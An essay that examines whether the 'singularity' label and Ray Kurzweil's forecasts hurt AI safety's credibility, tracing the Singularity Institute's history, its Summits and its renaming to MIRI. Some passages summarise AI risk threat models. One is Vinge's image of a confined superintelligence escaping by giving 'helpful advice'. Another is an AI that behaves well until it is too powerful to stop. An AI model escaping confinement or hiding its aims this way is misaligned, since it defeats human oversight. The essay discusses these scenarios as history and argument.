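# The Singularity Label, Ray Kurzweil and the Credibility of AI Safety among Machine Learning Researchers

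## Three meanings of "the singularity" and the question to be tested

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, usually machine intelligence. Writers have used the term for at least three ideas. The first is that machines able to redesign themselves would improve at a runaway pace. The second is that nobody can forecast what happens after minds greater than human ones appear. The third is that technology advances exponentially, fast enough to transform human life by a foreseeable date. This third idea comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose 2005 book introduced the term to a wide audience.

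Organised concern about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, developed in the same circles. The first organisation devoted to it was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and kept that name until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI safety, the research and advocacy that aim to reduce AI risk, met a cool reception among machine learning researchers. One explanation is that they heard "singularity", thought of Kurzweil and stopped listening. Testing that explanation requires separating the word's meanings, because a researcher could think Kurzweil's curves worthless and still have no answer to the argument about self-improving machines.

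### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

The worry predates the "singularity" label. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traced the worry to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965).

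Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. He was also hopeful, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later literature on AI risk is about whether that condition would hold.

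In a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later reported, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, took up the term in the 1980s. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print.

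The essay people cite, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity and thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Superhuman intellect might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. After that, he argued, existing models of the world would stop working. Vinge first noticed the problem in his own trade, where science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the event between 2005 and 2030, largely because of steady progress in hardware.

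Vinge was much gloomier than Good, and anyone who learned about the singularity from him also learned about AI risk. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, and he thought attempts to confine the machine would fail. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given years of his own time, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour looser, more dangerous designs.

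### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used "the singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He called this period neither utopian nor dystopian, though he promised that people would live as long as they want. He attributed this change to the "law of accelerating returns", which he had already set out in a 2001 essay of the same name.

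The law starts from feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up, and Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. For computing he wrote down a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then V grows at a rate proportional to itself:

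dV/dt = kV, so V = V₀e^(kt)

This is plain exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so the growth rate k rises over time. He compared this model with 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. The model's result depends on the assumption that the next piece of knowledge will be as easy to find and as useful as the last one, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

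Kurzweil generalised from computing to technology as a whole. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years.

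The hardware dates come from the same kind of extrapolation. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He argued that even if the brain estimate was off by a factor of ten or more, the dates would shift by only a few years because the growth is exponential.

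Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone does not think, and he expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. In 2005 he forecast that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept 2029 for the Turing test and about 2045 for the singularity, by which time he expects people to have merged with AI and extended their minds many millions of times over. The sequel also stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor and that no rate of change becomes infinite. His critics have objected more to the word "law" than to the arithmetic. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, finds it striking that Kurzweil treats an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

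### Why the curve settles so little

A quantity that grows exponentially today may be on the lower part of an S-curve, which rises in almost the same way and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Take an exponential E that starts at 1, and an S-curve S that also starts at 1, has the same initial drive to grow, and has a ceiling of 1,000. The standard (logistic) formula gives

S = 1,000 / (1 + 999/E)

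and if E doubles every year, the two compare like this:

| Years elapsed | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 |
| 10.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 13.3 | 10,000 | 909 |

For the first three years the gap stays below one per cent, and ordinary measurement noise would hide it. When the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve is nine per cent lower, which a careful observer might notice or put down to a bad year. When the exponential reaches 1,000, the difference is a factor of two and is obvious. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from the early data, because raising it from 1,000 to one million would change the S-curve's value in the first row only from 9.9 to 10.0.

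Kurzweil knew this objection and partly accepted it. He wrote that every particular method of computing follows an S-curve and levels off, but that a new method then takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. By his count, computing had already gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. This is a fair reply about the past, but for the future it still assumes that a successor will always arrive in time, and the old curve contains no information about that. So a machine learning researcher had an ordinary technical reason to doubt the dates, the same one that makes people in the field wary of any model fitted to one range of data and applied far outside it.

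### Three schools, and what the risk argument needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had already complained about this confusion. In a post on the institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates named |
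|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and soon produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Event horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than gadgets would | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise dates | Kurzweil |

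Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would leave the old curve once machines were doing the research. Yudkowsky was annoyed when people mashed all these ideas into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, the second-hand impression that some nerds believe an unspecified huge thing is about to happen and that the whole business is "geek religion".

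The argument for AI risk needs only the intelligence explosion. The clearest evidence is a short paper from the institute itself, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), which begins with Good's feedback loop. It then argues that human survival takes scarce resources and that an AI pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for them, so indifference, without malice, would be enough to kill people. The paper adds that such an AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and that safety measures would have to exist before the explosion because it might be sudden.

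None of these steps depends on Kurzweil's curve. Yudkowsky and colleagues say they do not know when the explosion will come, and they suspect that AI is a software problem needing new insight, "not a hardware problem that will fall to Moore's Law". Hardware plays a smaller part in their argument. If the software arrives late, there may by then be a glut of cheap machines to run it on, which would make the explosion faster.

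The argument also does not need Vinge's wall, and the institute's programme would make little sense if nothing beyond the wall could be predicted. In 2007 Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to explain the event horizon, since anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as it does. In the 2010 paper, Deep Blue illustrates what a designer can still know. Inspecting the program cannot establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it can show that the program searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. The institute hoped to get guarantees of that kind about what an AI is trying to do.

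The widely read books and essays mixed these ideas together, although they can be clearly separated. Vinge quotes Good at length. Kurzweil quotes both of them, and he lists machines that repeatedly improve their own design among the principles of his singularity. His quotation from Good ends at "the last invention that man need ever make" and leaves out the proviso about control, although a later chapter discusses dangers, including "unfriendly" AI. The institute's 2010 abstract states that later authors call the intelligence explosion "the Singularity", and cites Kurzweil and Vinge. A researcher who took all of this for one doctrine was being careless, but these texts made the mistake easier to make.

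Transhumanism made the meanings of "the singularity" harder to separate. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, including the limits on lifespan and intelligence. Kurzweil's singularity is a transhumanist future with predicted dates, in which microscopic robots reverse ageing and computers extend minds, and the same people discussed both. When his essay on accelerating returns first appeared online, Molloy (2001) copied the whole text to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, in case it vanished from the web. One posting is weak evidence about a movement, but the Extropians also had their own definition of the singularity, which Yudkowsky criticised. This association is relevant to how AI risk looked to people who encountered it alongside plans to abolish death, but not to whether Good's feedback loop would run.

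### The claim and its rivals

The charge that Kurzweil and the singularity label damaged AI safety contains three separate assertions:

1. Machine learning researchers linked AI risk with Kurzweil and the singularity.
2. That link caused dismissal which the argument alone would not have caused.
3. The effect lasted.

Evidence of the link is fairly easy to find, such as a researcher bringing up Kurzweil when asked about AI risk. It is much harder to show that the link changed the researcher's opinion, because that depends on what the same researcher would have thought of the argument without the association. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 in 100 researchers dismiss AI risk when it is presented under the singularity label, and that 50 in 100 would dismiss the same argument under a neutral one. The label then accounts for ten dismissals, and a critic who blamed it for all 60 would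 overstate its effect sixfold. An association that has this effect is a credibility liability, meaning that it makes an audience discount a claim before examining the case for it. Testing whether the effect lasted requires comparable evidence from different years, but AI systems also became far more capable over those years. That change is a confound, another factor that could explain the same result.

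The other 50 in the illustration had their own reasons, and real researchers could have had several good ones. Some may have disagreed with the content. Good's loop might stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and Yudkowsky and colleagues list diminishing returns as a pressure against the explosion. Others may have thought the danger too remote to spend time on. The 2010 paper gives that objection its own section and concedes that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, that the optimists of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, had been badly wrong, and that nobody could be very confident it would arrive within a few decades. It replies that the same ignorance rules out confidence that human-level AI is far off, and that the stakes are large. A researcher might reasonably have found that reply too weak to justify changing careers. Many other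 researchers may not have dismissed the argument at all, because they had never come across it.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist compares Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The journalist considers both men smart but finds their beliefs preposterous. The comparison sounds very much like the "geek religion" reaction, but it may equally be a blunt judgement of Yudkowsky's belief itself, which the journalist would have reached even if Kurzweil had never published anything.

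The explanations can also influence one another. Someone may think AI risk is remote because they doubted Kurzweil's dates and assumed the risk argument depended on them. A word in a title can also act as a source cue, which is information about who is speaking, or in what vocabulary, that a reader uses to decide whether to continue. A researcher who stopped reading a paper after seeing "Singularity Institute" on its cover page would truthfully answer in a survey that they had never read the argument, and would be counted as unfamiliar with it.

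## The Singularity Institute's own record: the Summits, the gains and the change of name

Surveys miss readers who stop reading a paper when they see the Singularity Institute's name on the cover, but the Institute's staff and supporters passed on a few stories of this happening. They also had reasons to like the name, which had helped them attract well-known speakers, press coverage and some money.

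### From building the singularity to warning about it

The institute took its name from its first goal. On 1 January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, put *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) online. He proposed to reach the singularity through open-source software that would start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. One of the steps was "Starting a Singularity Institute". He used "the singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to achieve it by building a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself through the feedback loop Good had described until it could decide what to do next.

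Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records how the institute's stated purpose changed on its US tax forms. From 2000 to 2006, the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay good for people. From 2007, it was to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. In 2010, the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

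A copy of Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the institute turned from accelerating AI to managing its risks in 2005. The tax forms suggest a slower change. The word "Friendly" appears in them from the start, and the institute still wanted to build the machine for several years after 2005. It launched its own programming language in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Yudkowsky's own views changed earlier. According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

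For much of its first decade, the organisation was trying to bring about the singularity while also warning that it could go terribly wrong. Outsiders could understandably have been unsure whether it wanted to promote the singularity or prevent it. When the name changed, one supporter joked that the old one should have ended "for or against Artificial Intelligence".

The institute chose its early audience, which was largely transhumanist. Yudkowsky posted his plan to the Extropians' list and to another called "transhuman". The institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and gave a presentation on AI and existential risk at a life-extension conference in 2005. Kurzweil's fame in 2005 made the institute's existing ties to transhumanism much more visible.

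### Seven Summits

The institute became widely known through the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and ran every year until 2012. Accounts of who founded it differ. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits the institute alone. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, adds Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor. Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, later bought the conference. Its press release (Singularity University, 2012) credits the institute near the top, but further down it credits Kurzweil and Thiel without mentioning the institute.

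Kurzweil's formal role in the institute was smaller than it looked. Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that Kurzweil served on its board in varying capacities up to 2010. A commenter who had seen the board's minutes replied that Kurzweil probably attended one meeting at most. Because of a miscommunication, he apparently did not know for most of that time that he was a member. He did, however, appear on stage at the Summit more regularly than anyone else.

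| Year | Place | A session with Kurzweil | Some of the AI researchers who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? | Sebastian Thrun |
| 2007 | San Francisco | A dialogue with Ray Kurzweil | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig |
| 2008 | San Jose | Exponential progress in information technologies | Cynthia Breazeal |
| 2009 | New York | Critics of the singularity | Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber |
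| 2010 | San Francisco | The mind and how to build one | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Terry Sejnowski |
| 2011 | New York | From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test | David Ferrucci, Dileep George |
| 2012 | San Francisco | How to Create a Mind | Melanie Mitchell, Peter Norvig |

The right-hand column is evidence against the idea that the word "singularity" kept serious researchers away. Thrun worked on Google's driverless car, Brooks was among the world's best-known roboticists, Schmidhuber and Sejnowski were pioneers of neural networks, and Ferrucci led the IBM team behind Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Norvig and Stuart Russell wrote the standard AI textbook. Its third edition came out in December 2009, two years after Norvig's first Summit talk, and according to Timelines it was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky. The chronology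 doesn't connect the talk with the citation, but the institute's name clearly had not put off Norvig and Russell.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who led the revival of neural networks that took over the field after 2012, appear in none of the seven lists. The lists don't show whether they declined or were never invited.

Speaking at the Summit also committed a researcher to very little. Fox called the Summit the institute's "premier PR mechanism" and thought the speakers tacitly endorsed the institute's seriousness "if not its views". They talked about whatever interested them, and he considered the event "always off-topic" for an organisation concerned with AI risk. Another supporter found it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute.

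The archive supports Fox's account. It lists 21 sessions for 2010, and only one title, "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.", refers to making AI safe. Others include "AI against aging", "Evolution of post-human intelligence" and "Modifying the boundary between life and death". The 2011 list has 24 sessions, including Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in Friendly AI and "Project 'Immortality 2045'". The earlier years had more about risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risks in 2006, and in 2007 Yudkowsky gave one talk on Friendly AI and another on the three schools of the singularity. He also took part in the dialogue with Kurzweil that year, which blurred the distinction he was drawing.

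In the Singularity Institute's August 2011 *Strategic Plan*, its president, Michael Vassar, claimed that the Summit drew about 1,000 attendees a year and coverage in *TIME*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. MIRI later put the usual attendance at over 800. A machine learning researcher who had heard of the institute had therefore very likely heard of it through a conference where Kurzweil spoke every year and AI risk was a minority interest. It was fair for such a researcher to associate the institute with Kurzweil, given what it was showing the public.

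### What the name brought in

The institute's staff saw the Summit as an asset. The 2011 plan describes it as beginning to make a profit while reaching more people. In its priorities for the next year, the Singularity Institute noted that the Summit spread its message, raised funds and "sometimes" brought in new top-level researchers. It named three speakers who had gone on to do relevant work: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. The plan does not play down the association with Kurzweil. It lists him first among its examples of prestigious speakers, and it includes his website, KurzweilAI.net, among the places where the institute meant to keep publishing articles.

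It is harder to say how much of this support came from the label. Thiel is the clearest case of a large donor. Timelines shows that he matched donations to the institute up to $100,000 between December 2005 and February 2006, and joined its board of advisers that February, three months before the first Summit. The conference therefore did not attract him, though the word may have. He or his foundation continued to fund the institute until 2015.

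Donors also found the institute in other ways. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans together offered to match up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010–11. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* counted Evans among the people who had come through the institute's writings about AI. Several of the larger donors first learned of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. The novel also brought in the volunteer thanked in the December 2012 newsletter for transcribing that year's Summit talks.

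GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) shows how the two channels mixed. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, reported that its followers had asked several times what a donation to the institute was worth. The post is named after the Summit, but its author knew the subject only from two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Vassar.

Yudkowsky had written at length on both blogs about how to reason well, and Less Wrong became the institute's main source of recruits. By 2011 it had over 100,000 visitors a month, and many of the institute's visiting fellows had discovered the organisation there. Zack M. Davis, a member of this community, argued in a 2025 letter to the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz that its success had little to do with Kurzweil-style visions. Davis thought readers fluent in science and technology found the writing on rationality credible,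 whereas talk of immortality and nanotechnology lacked that credibility from the start and reminded people of religion. He wanted Metz to drop the religious comparison from his reporting, which may have shaped his account. Davis's own route into the community fits his argument only partly. The blog drew him to a 2008 meetup for Overcoming Bias readers, where he met Vassar. He had not attended that year's Summit in San Jose, but the meetup was held after it and because of it.

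The most consequential result of a Summit was probably the first investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who was about to found the company, spoke at the San Francisco Summit on using neuroscience to build AGI. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get the invitation, and that the talk was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. His opening slide carried the company's logo, the first public sign that DeepMind existed. Thiel then invested £1.4 million of the £2 million the company raised.

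Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, so a second newspaper investigation of the same events is useful. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that the meeting took place at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house and that Yudkowsky made the introduction. They quote Hassabis as saying, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year". He had learned that Thiel loved chess and planned to use it to get his attention. According to Business Insider's summary of their report, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders the next day. Metz and colleagues do not mention the Summit, but they give the same year, the same long preparation and the same £1.4 million as Hodson. MIRI's archive confirms the talk, so the two accounts are consistent.

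Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. He pointed out in a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about one per cent of the company.

The label may not deserve credit for DeepMind's first funding. Hassabis came to the Summit to meet Thiel, and all three founders already had a connection to Yudkowsky, who might have introduced them without any conference. There is one hint that the label's strangeness helped. A 2026 *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because building AGI was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he had stopped because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. An investor who looks for ideas that respectable people reject may like the strangeness that puts academics off.

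### The naming discussion of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011. In 2012, before any sale had been publicly mentioned, he asked the institute's online supporters whether it should drop "singularity" from its name. He opened with the story of a potential supporter who had come across the institute's website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. The potential supporter sent the institute's short summary of its case to an AI researcher, who replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. Muehlhauser concluded that the researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and apparently not read the summary, which contained nothing about accelerating change.

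Muehlhauser thought that before 2005 "singularity" had usually meant an intelligence explosion or the arrival of superintelligence. He blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near* for leading most people to take it to mean Kurzweil's curves. A friend in Britain had told him that he never used the word when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew considered that sort of singularity "a bit mental". Muehlhauser wondered how many other smart people the institute was losing this way.

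Explaining the different kinds of singularity could make matters worse, even though a misunderstood technical term can normally be corrected in a sentence. A participant in the discussion pointed out that someone who already associates the word with technology curves will hear the explanation as doctrinal squabbling among cranks and feel entitled to ignore it.

One participant suggested another explanation for the researcher's reply, which was that the researcher may have read or skimmed the summary. Its first paragraph had a line about AI that would "snowball" beyond some threshold, and a hurried reader could easily take that for Kurzweil's idea. This is more plausible because the newsletter of December 2012 calls *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* the institute's "concise summary", and that paper's abstract cites Kurzweil. Another participant said that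 the summary did not mention him, so the website may have carried a different version. But if the researcher had the paper, Kurzweil's name was on its first page, and renaming the institute would not have removed it. Someone suggested an easier remedy, a one-sentence disclaimer near the top.

Another supporter had direct experience of a highly intelligent, "prestigious academic type" who dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. This is in some ways better evidence than Muehlhauser's story, since the commenter was there and didn't have to infer the reason from a reply. But the comment omits the academic's field and what the academic said. A different supporter guessed, reasonably, that a famous researcher or donor might agree with the institute's work and still not want to appear beside the word "Singularity".

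One commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether there was any rigorous evidence that the institute needed a new name, or whether it was about to make an expensive and risky move "on the basis of mere anecdote". Nobody produced such evidence. Muehlhauser had promised some market testing, but it would compare possible names, not measure how many readers the old name had lost.

Some people also saw advantages in keeping the word. One commenter argued that people interested in accelerating change would naturally come across the institute, and that some of them were smart, comfortable with weird ideas and used to thinking about the far future. The commenter suggested that Louie Helm, later the institute's deputy director, had found it this way. But according to the comment under *The Singularity Wars* that explained how Evans arrived, Helm, like Evans, came through the writings about AI. The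 word could still have led him to those writings, but the example is weak support. Someone else thought "singularity" distinguished the institute from the many academic bodies with "artificial intelligence" in their names.

Another participant thought the name was the wrong thing to worry about. The institute warned that building AGI without proof of safety was dangerous, yet, as far as this commenter could tell from its website, two of its listed advisers were trying to build it. A sceptical researcher who noticed this would have had a complaint that changing the name could not resolve.

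The alternative names also had drawbacks. Muehlhauser's list included the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Commenters thought "safety" sounded juvenile or made people think of Hollywood, "Friendly" sounded naive to anyone who did not know the jargon, and "architectures" suggested earthquake-proof buildings. Hardly anyone outside the community had heard of Good. A change of name would not have ended all of the dismissal, because even a plain description of the subject reminded people of films about killer robots.

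The discussion shows that people inside the institute believed the name was losing them support. Muehlhauser is a credible witness on that point because he was arguing against his own taste, having told readers that he was as fond of the old name as they were. There is very little evidence of how much support the name lost. Only one of the stories is certainly about an AI researcher, and Muehlhauser was not a party to that exchange. He did not tell readers whether the potential supporter went on to help the institute anyway. A thread that asks whether a name is a problem will also attract people who have seen it cause one, while nobody would have a story to tell about a researcher who read the paper and never thought about the title. The two dismissals could therefore be out of four cases or four hundred. Muehlhauser does not seem to have thought the matter was urgent, since he told supporters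 that the institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within the next year.

The science journalist John Horgan was among those who confused the two positions. He interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and admits that it "didn't go well", because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. His contact with the institute that year included a debate with Kurzweil on its stage in San Jose. In a later interview, published in Scientific American, he asked Yudkowsky how his view differed from Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky repeated his old objection to timing AI by Moore's law, doubted that merging with machines would produce the first superhuman minds, and thought it false to tell people that they were on course for a wonderful future by default. He added that "singularity" had become a "suitcase word" and that he had stopped using it. Horgan remained unconvinced, and went on to ask why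 he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy.

A notice from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory where Schmidhuber worked, is evidence on the other side. It invited colleagues to a half-hour talk on Friday 14 December 2012 by "our visitors from the Singularity Institute", and introduced them by reprinting Vassar's letter from the strategic plan, including the lines about the Summit and its thousand attendees. A serious AI group therefore received the institute under its old name, with the Summit as a credential. IDSIA was probably an unusually friendly audience, since Schmidhuber had spoken at the 2009 Summit, but it belongs in the count as much as the researcher who wrote back about Kurzweil.

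### A chapter that began with what it did not claim

Muehlhauser was already trying the easier remedy in print. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 book chapter he wrote with Anna Salamon, a colleague at the institute, was meant partly for newcomers. It argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion could destroy everything people value if nobody controls it but bring enormous benefits if somebody does. Muehlhauser and Salamon began by explaining what they were not claiming because, they said, people associated the word "singularity" with several ideas that the chapter would not defend.

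Most of the disclaimers in the first group are about Kurzweil's kind of forecasting. The chapter avoided detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even when each step is likely. It did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware determines progress in software, or that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, and here it cited Kurzweil's 2005 book. It did not even assume that progress in AI would speed up. By the Singularity Institute's own summary, the chapter was as agnostic about dates as the 2010 paper.

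Authors use the limited space at the start of an introductory chapter to address the misunderstandings they most expect, so these paragraphs are better evidence of what the institute feared than remarks in an online discussion. Kurzweil was one of several expected sources of misunderstanding. A second group of disclaimers concerned the make-up of the machine, such as whether it would be conscious, and was directed at philosophers like John Searle, who had argued that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The chapter also appeared in a volume called *Singularity Hypotheses*, so readers saw the word on the cover before they reached the disclaimer.

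### The sale and the official reason

The name changed much sooner than Muehlhauser had predicted, and the immediate cause was the sale of the brand. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it was buying the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the domain singularity.org. The institute was to continue "under a new brand to be determined" and help to produce the Summit in some later years. The sale meant that it had to change its name regardless of what AI researchers thought of the old one.

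That month's newsletter attributed the change to the need "to reduce brand confusion", and when MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013, it again said it wanted to avoid confusion between the institute and the university. The confusion was real. One supporter reported that almost everyone he spoke to who did not know both organisations well mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another briefly explained the sale to a man and then received a sales pitch from him that assumed the institute had *acquired* the Summit. A third had seen the mistake only once, in a British newspaper. Some graduates of Singularity University had begun to say "I was at Singularity last week", as one might say "at Harvard", and Fox took this as a sign that it was time to stop using the word.

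Confusion with the university and association with Kurzweil overlap, since the university was his. The supporters who complained about the confusion also described the association. One of them found that when he mentioned the Singularity Institute to people in the pub, those who knew the word said "ah, Kurzweil!". Muehlhauser came close to the subject in Singularity University's press release, where he said that the meaning of the word "has broadened" since 2000. As the seller, he could not politely have said much more in the buyer's announcement, and the remark doesn't prove anything about his motives. The worry about credibility may well have made the institute readier to sell, but the documents give other reasons for the sale that would have been enough on their own.

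The main reason for selling the Summit was that the institute was turning to research. Muehlhauser told supporters in December that it had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other projects. He said it now had enough backers to hire researchers if it could pay them, so it could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds from the sale went into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. The rationality training had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. MIRI's *March Newsletter* reported that the media director had left in January, after the sale and "major changes" to the public communications strategy. An organisation making this change would have had good reason to give up a popular conference, whatever it was called.

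The institute asked outsiders about its new name, and their answers are the only evidence in its record of researchers' opinions on naming that is more systematic than an anecdote. According to MIRI, its market research found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI pointed to the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute as models. According to Fox, "machine intelligence" also let the institute drop two embarrassing terms at once, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence". Fox said the second had been taboo in the software industry since the early 1990s, when funding and interest in AI collapsed.

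The market research confirms that by January 2013 the institute cared how its name sounded to potential research staff. It is much weaker evidence of what they thought of the old name. MIRI published no sample size, no questions and no comparison between "Singularity Institute" and any other name. "Partisan" might describe a name with "singularity" in it, but it would describe "AI Risk Reduction" just as well, and MIRI reported the remark in reply to people who worried that the new name was too vague. Neither announcement reports any researcher saying that the old name made them think of Kurzweil.

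## What AI researchers said in public, 2008 to 2017

AI researchers talked about Kurzweil and the singularity in public, usually because someone asked them. Unlike the institute's anecdotes, these statements come from named speakers, and anyone can check them. A researcher could be rude about Kurzweil without dismissing AI risk, so it matters in each case who brought up the singularity, whether anyone named Kurzweil, and whether the speaker extended the objection to AI risk or had a separate reason for not worrying.

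### The panel at Asilomar

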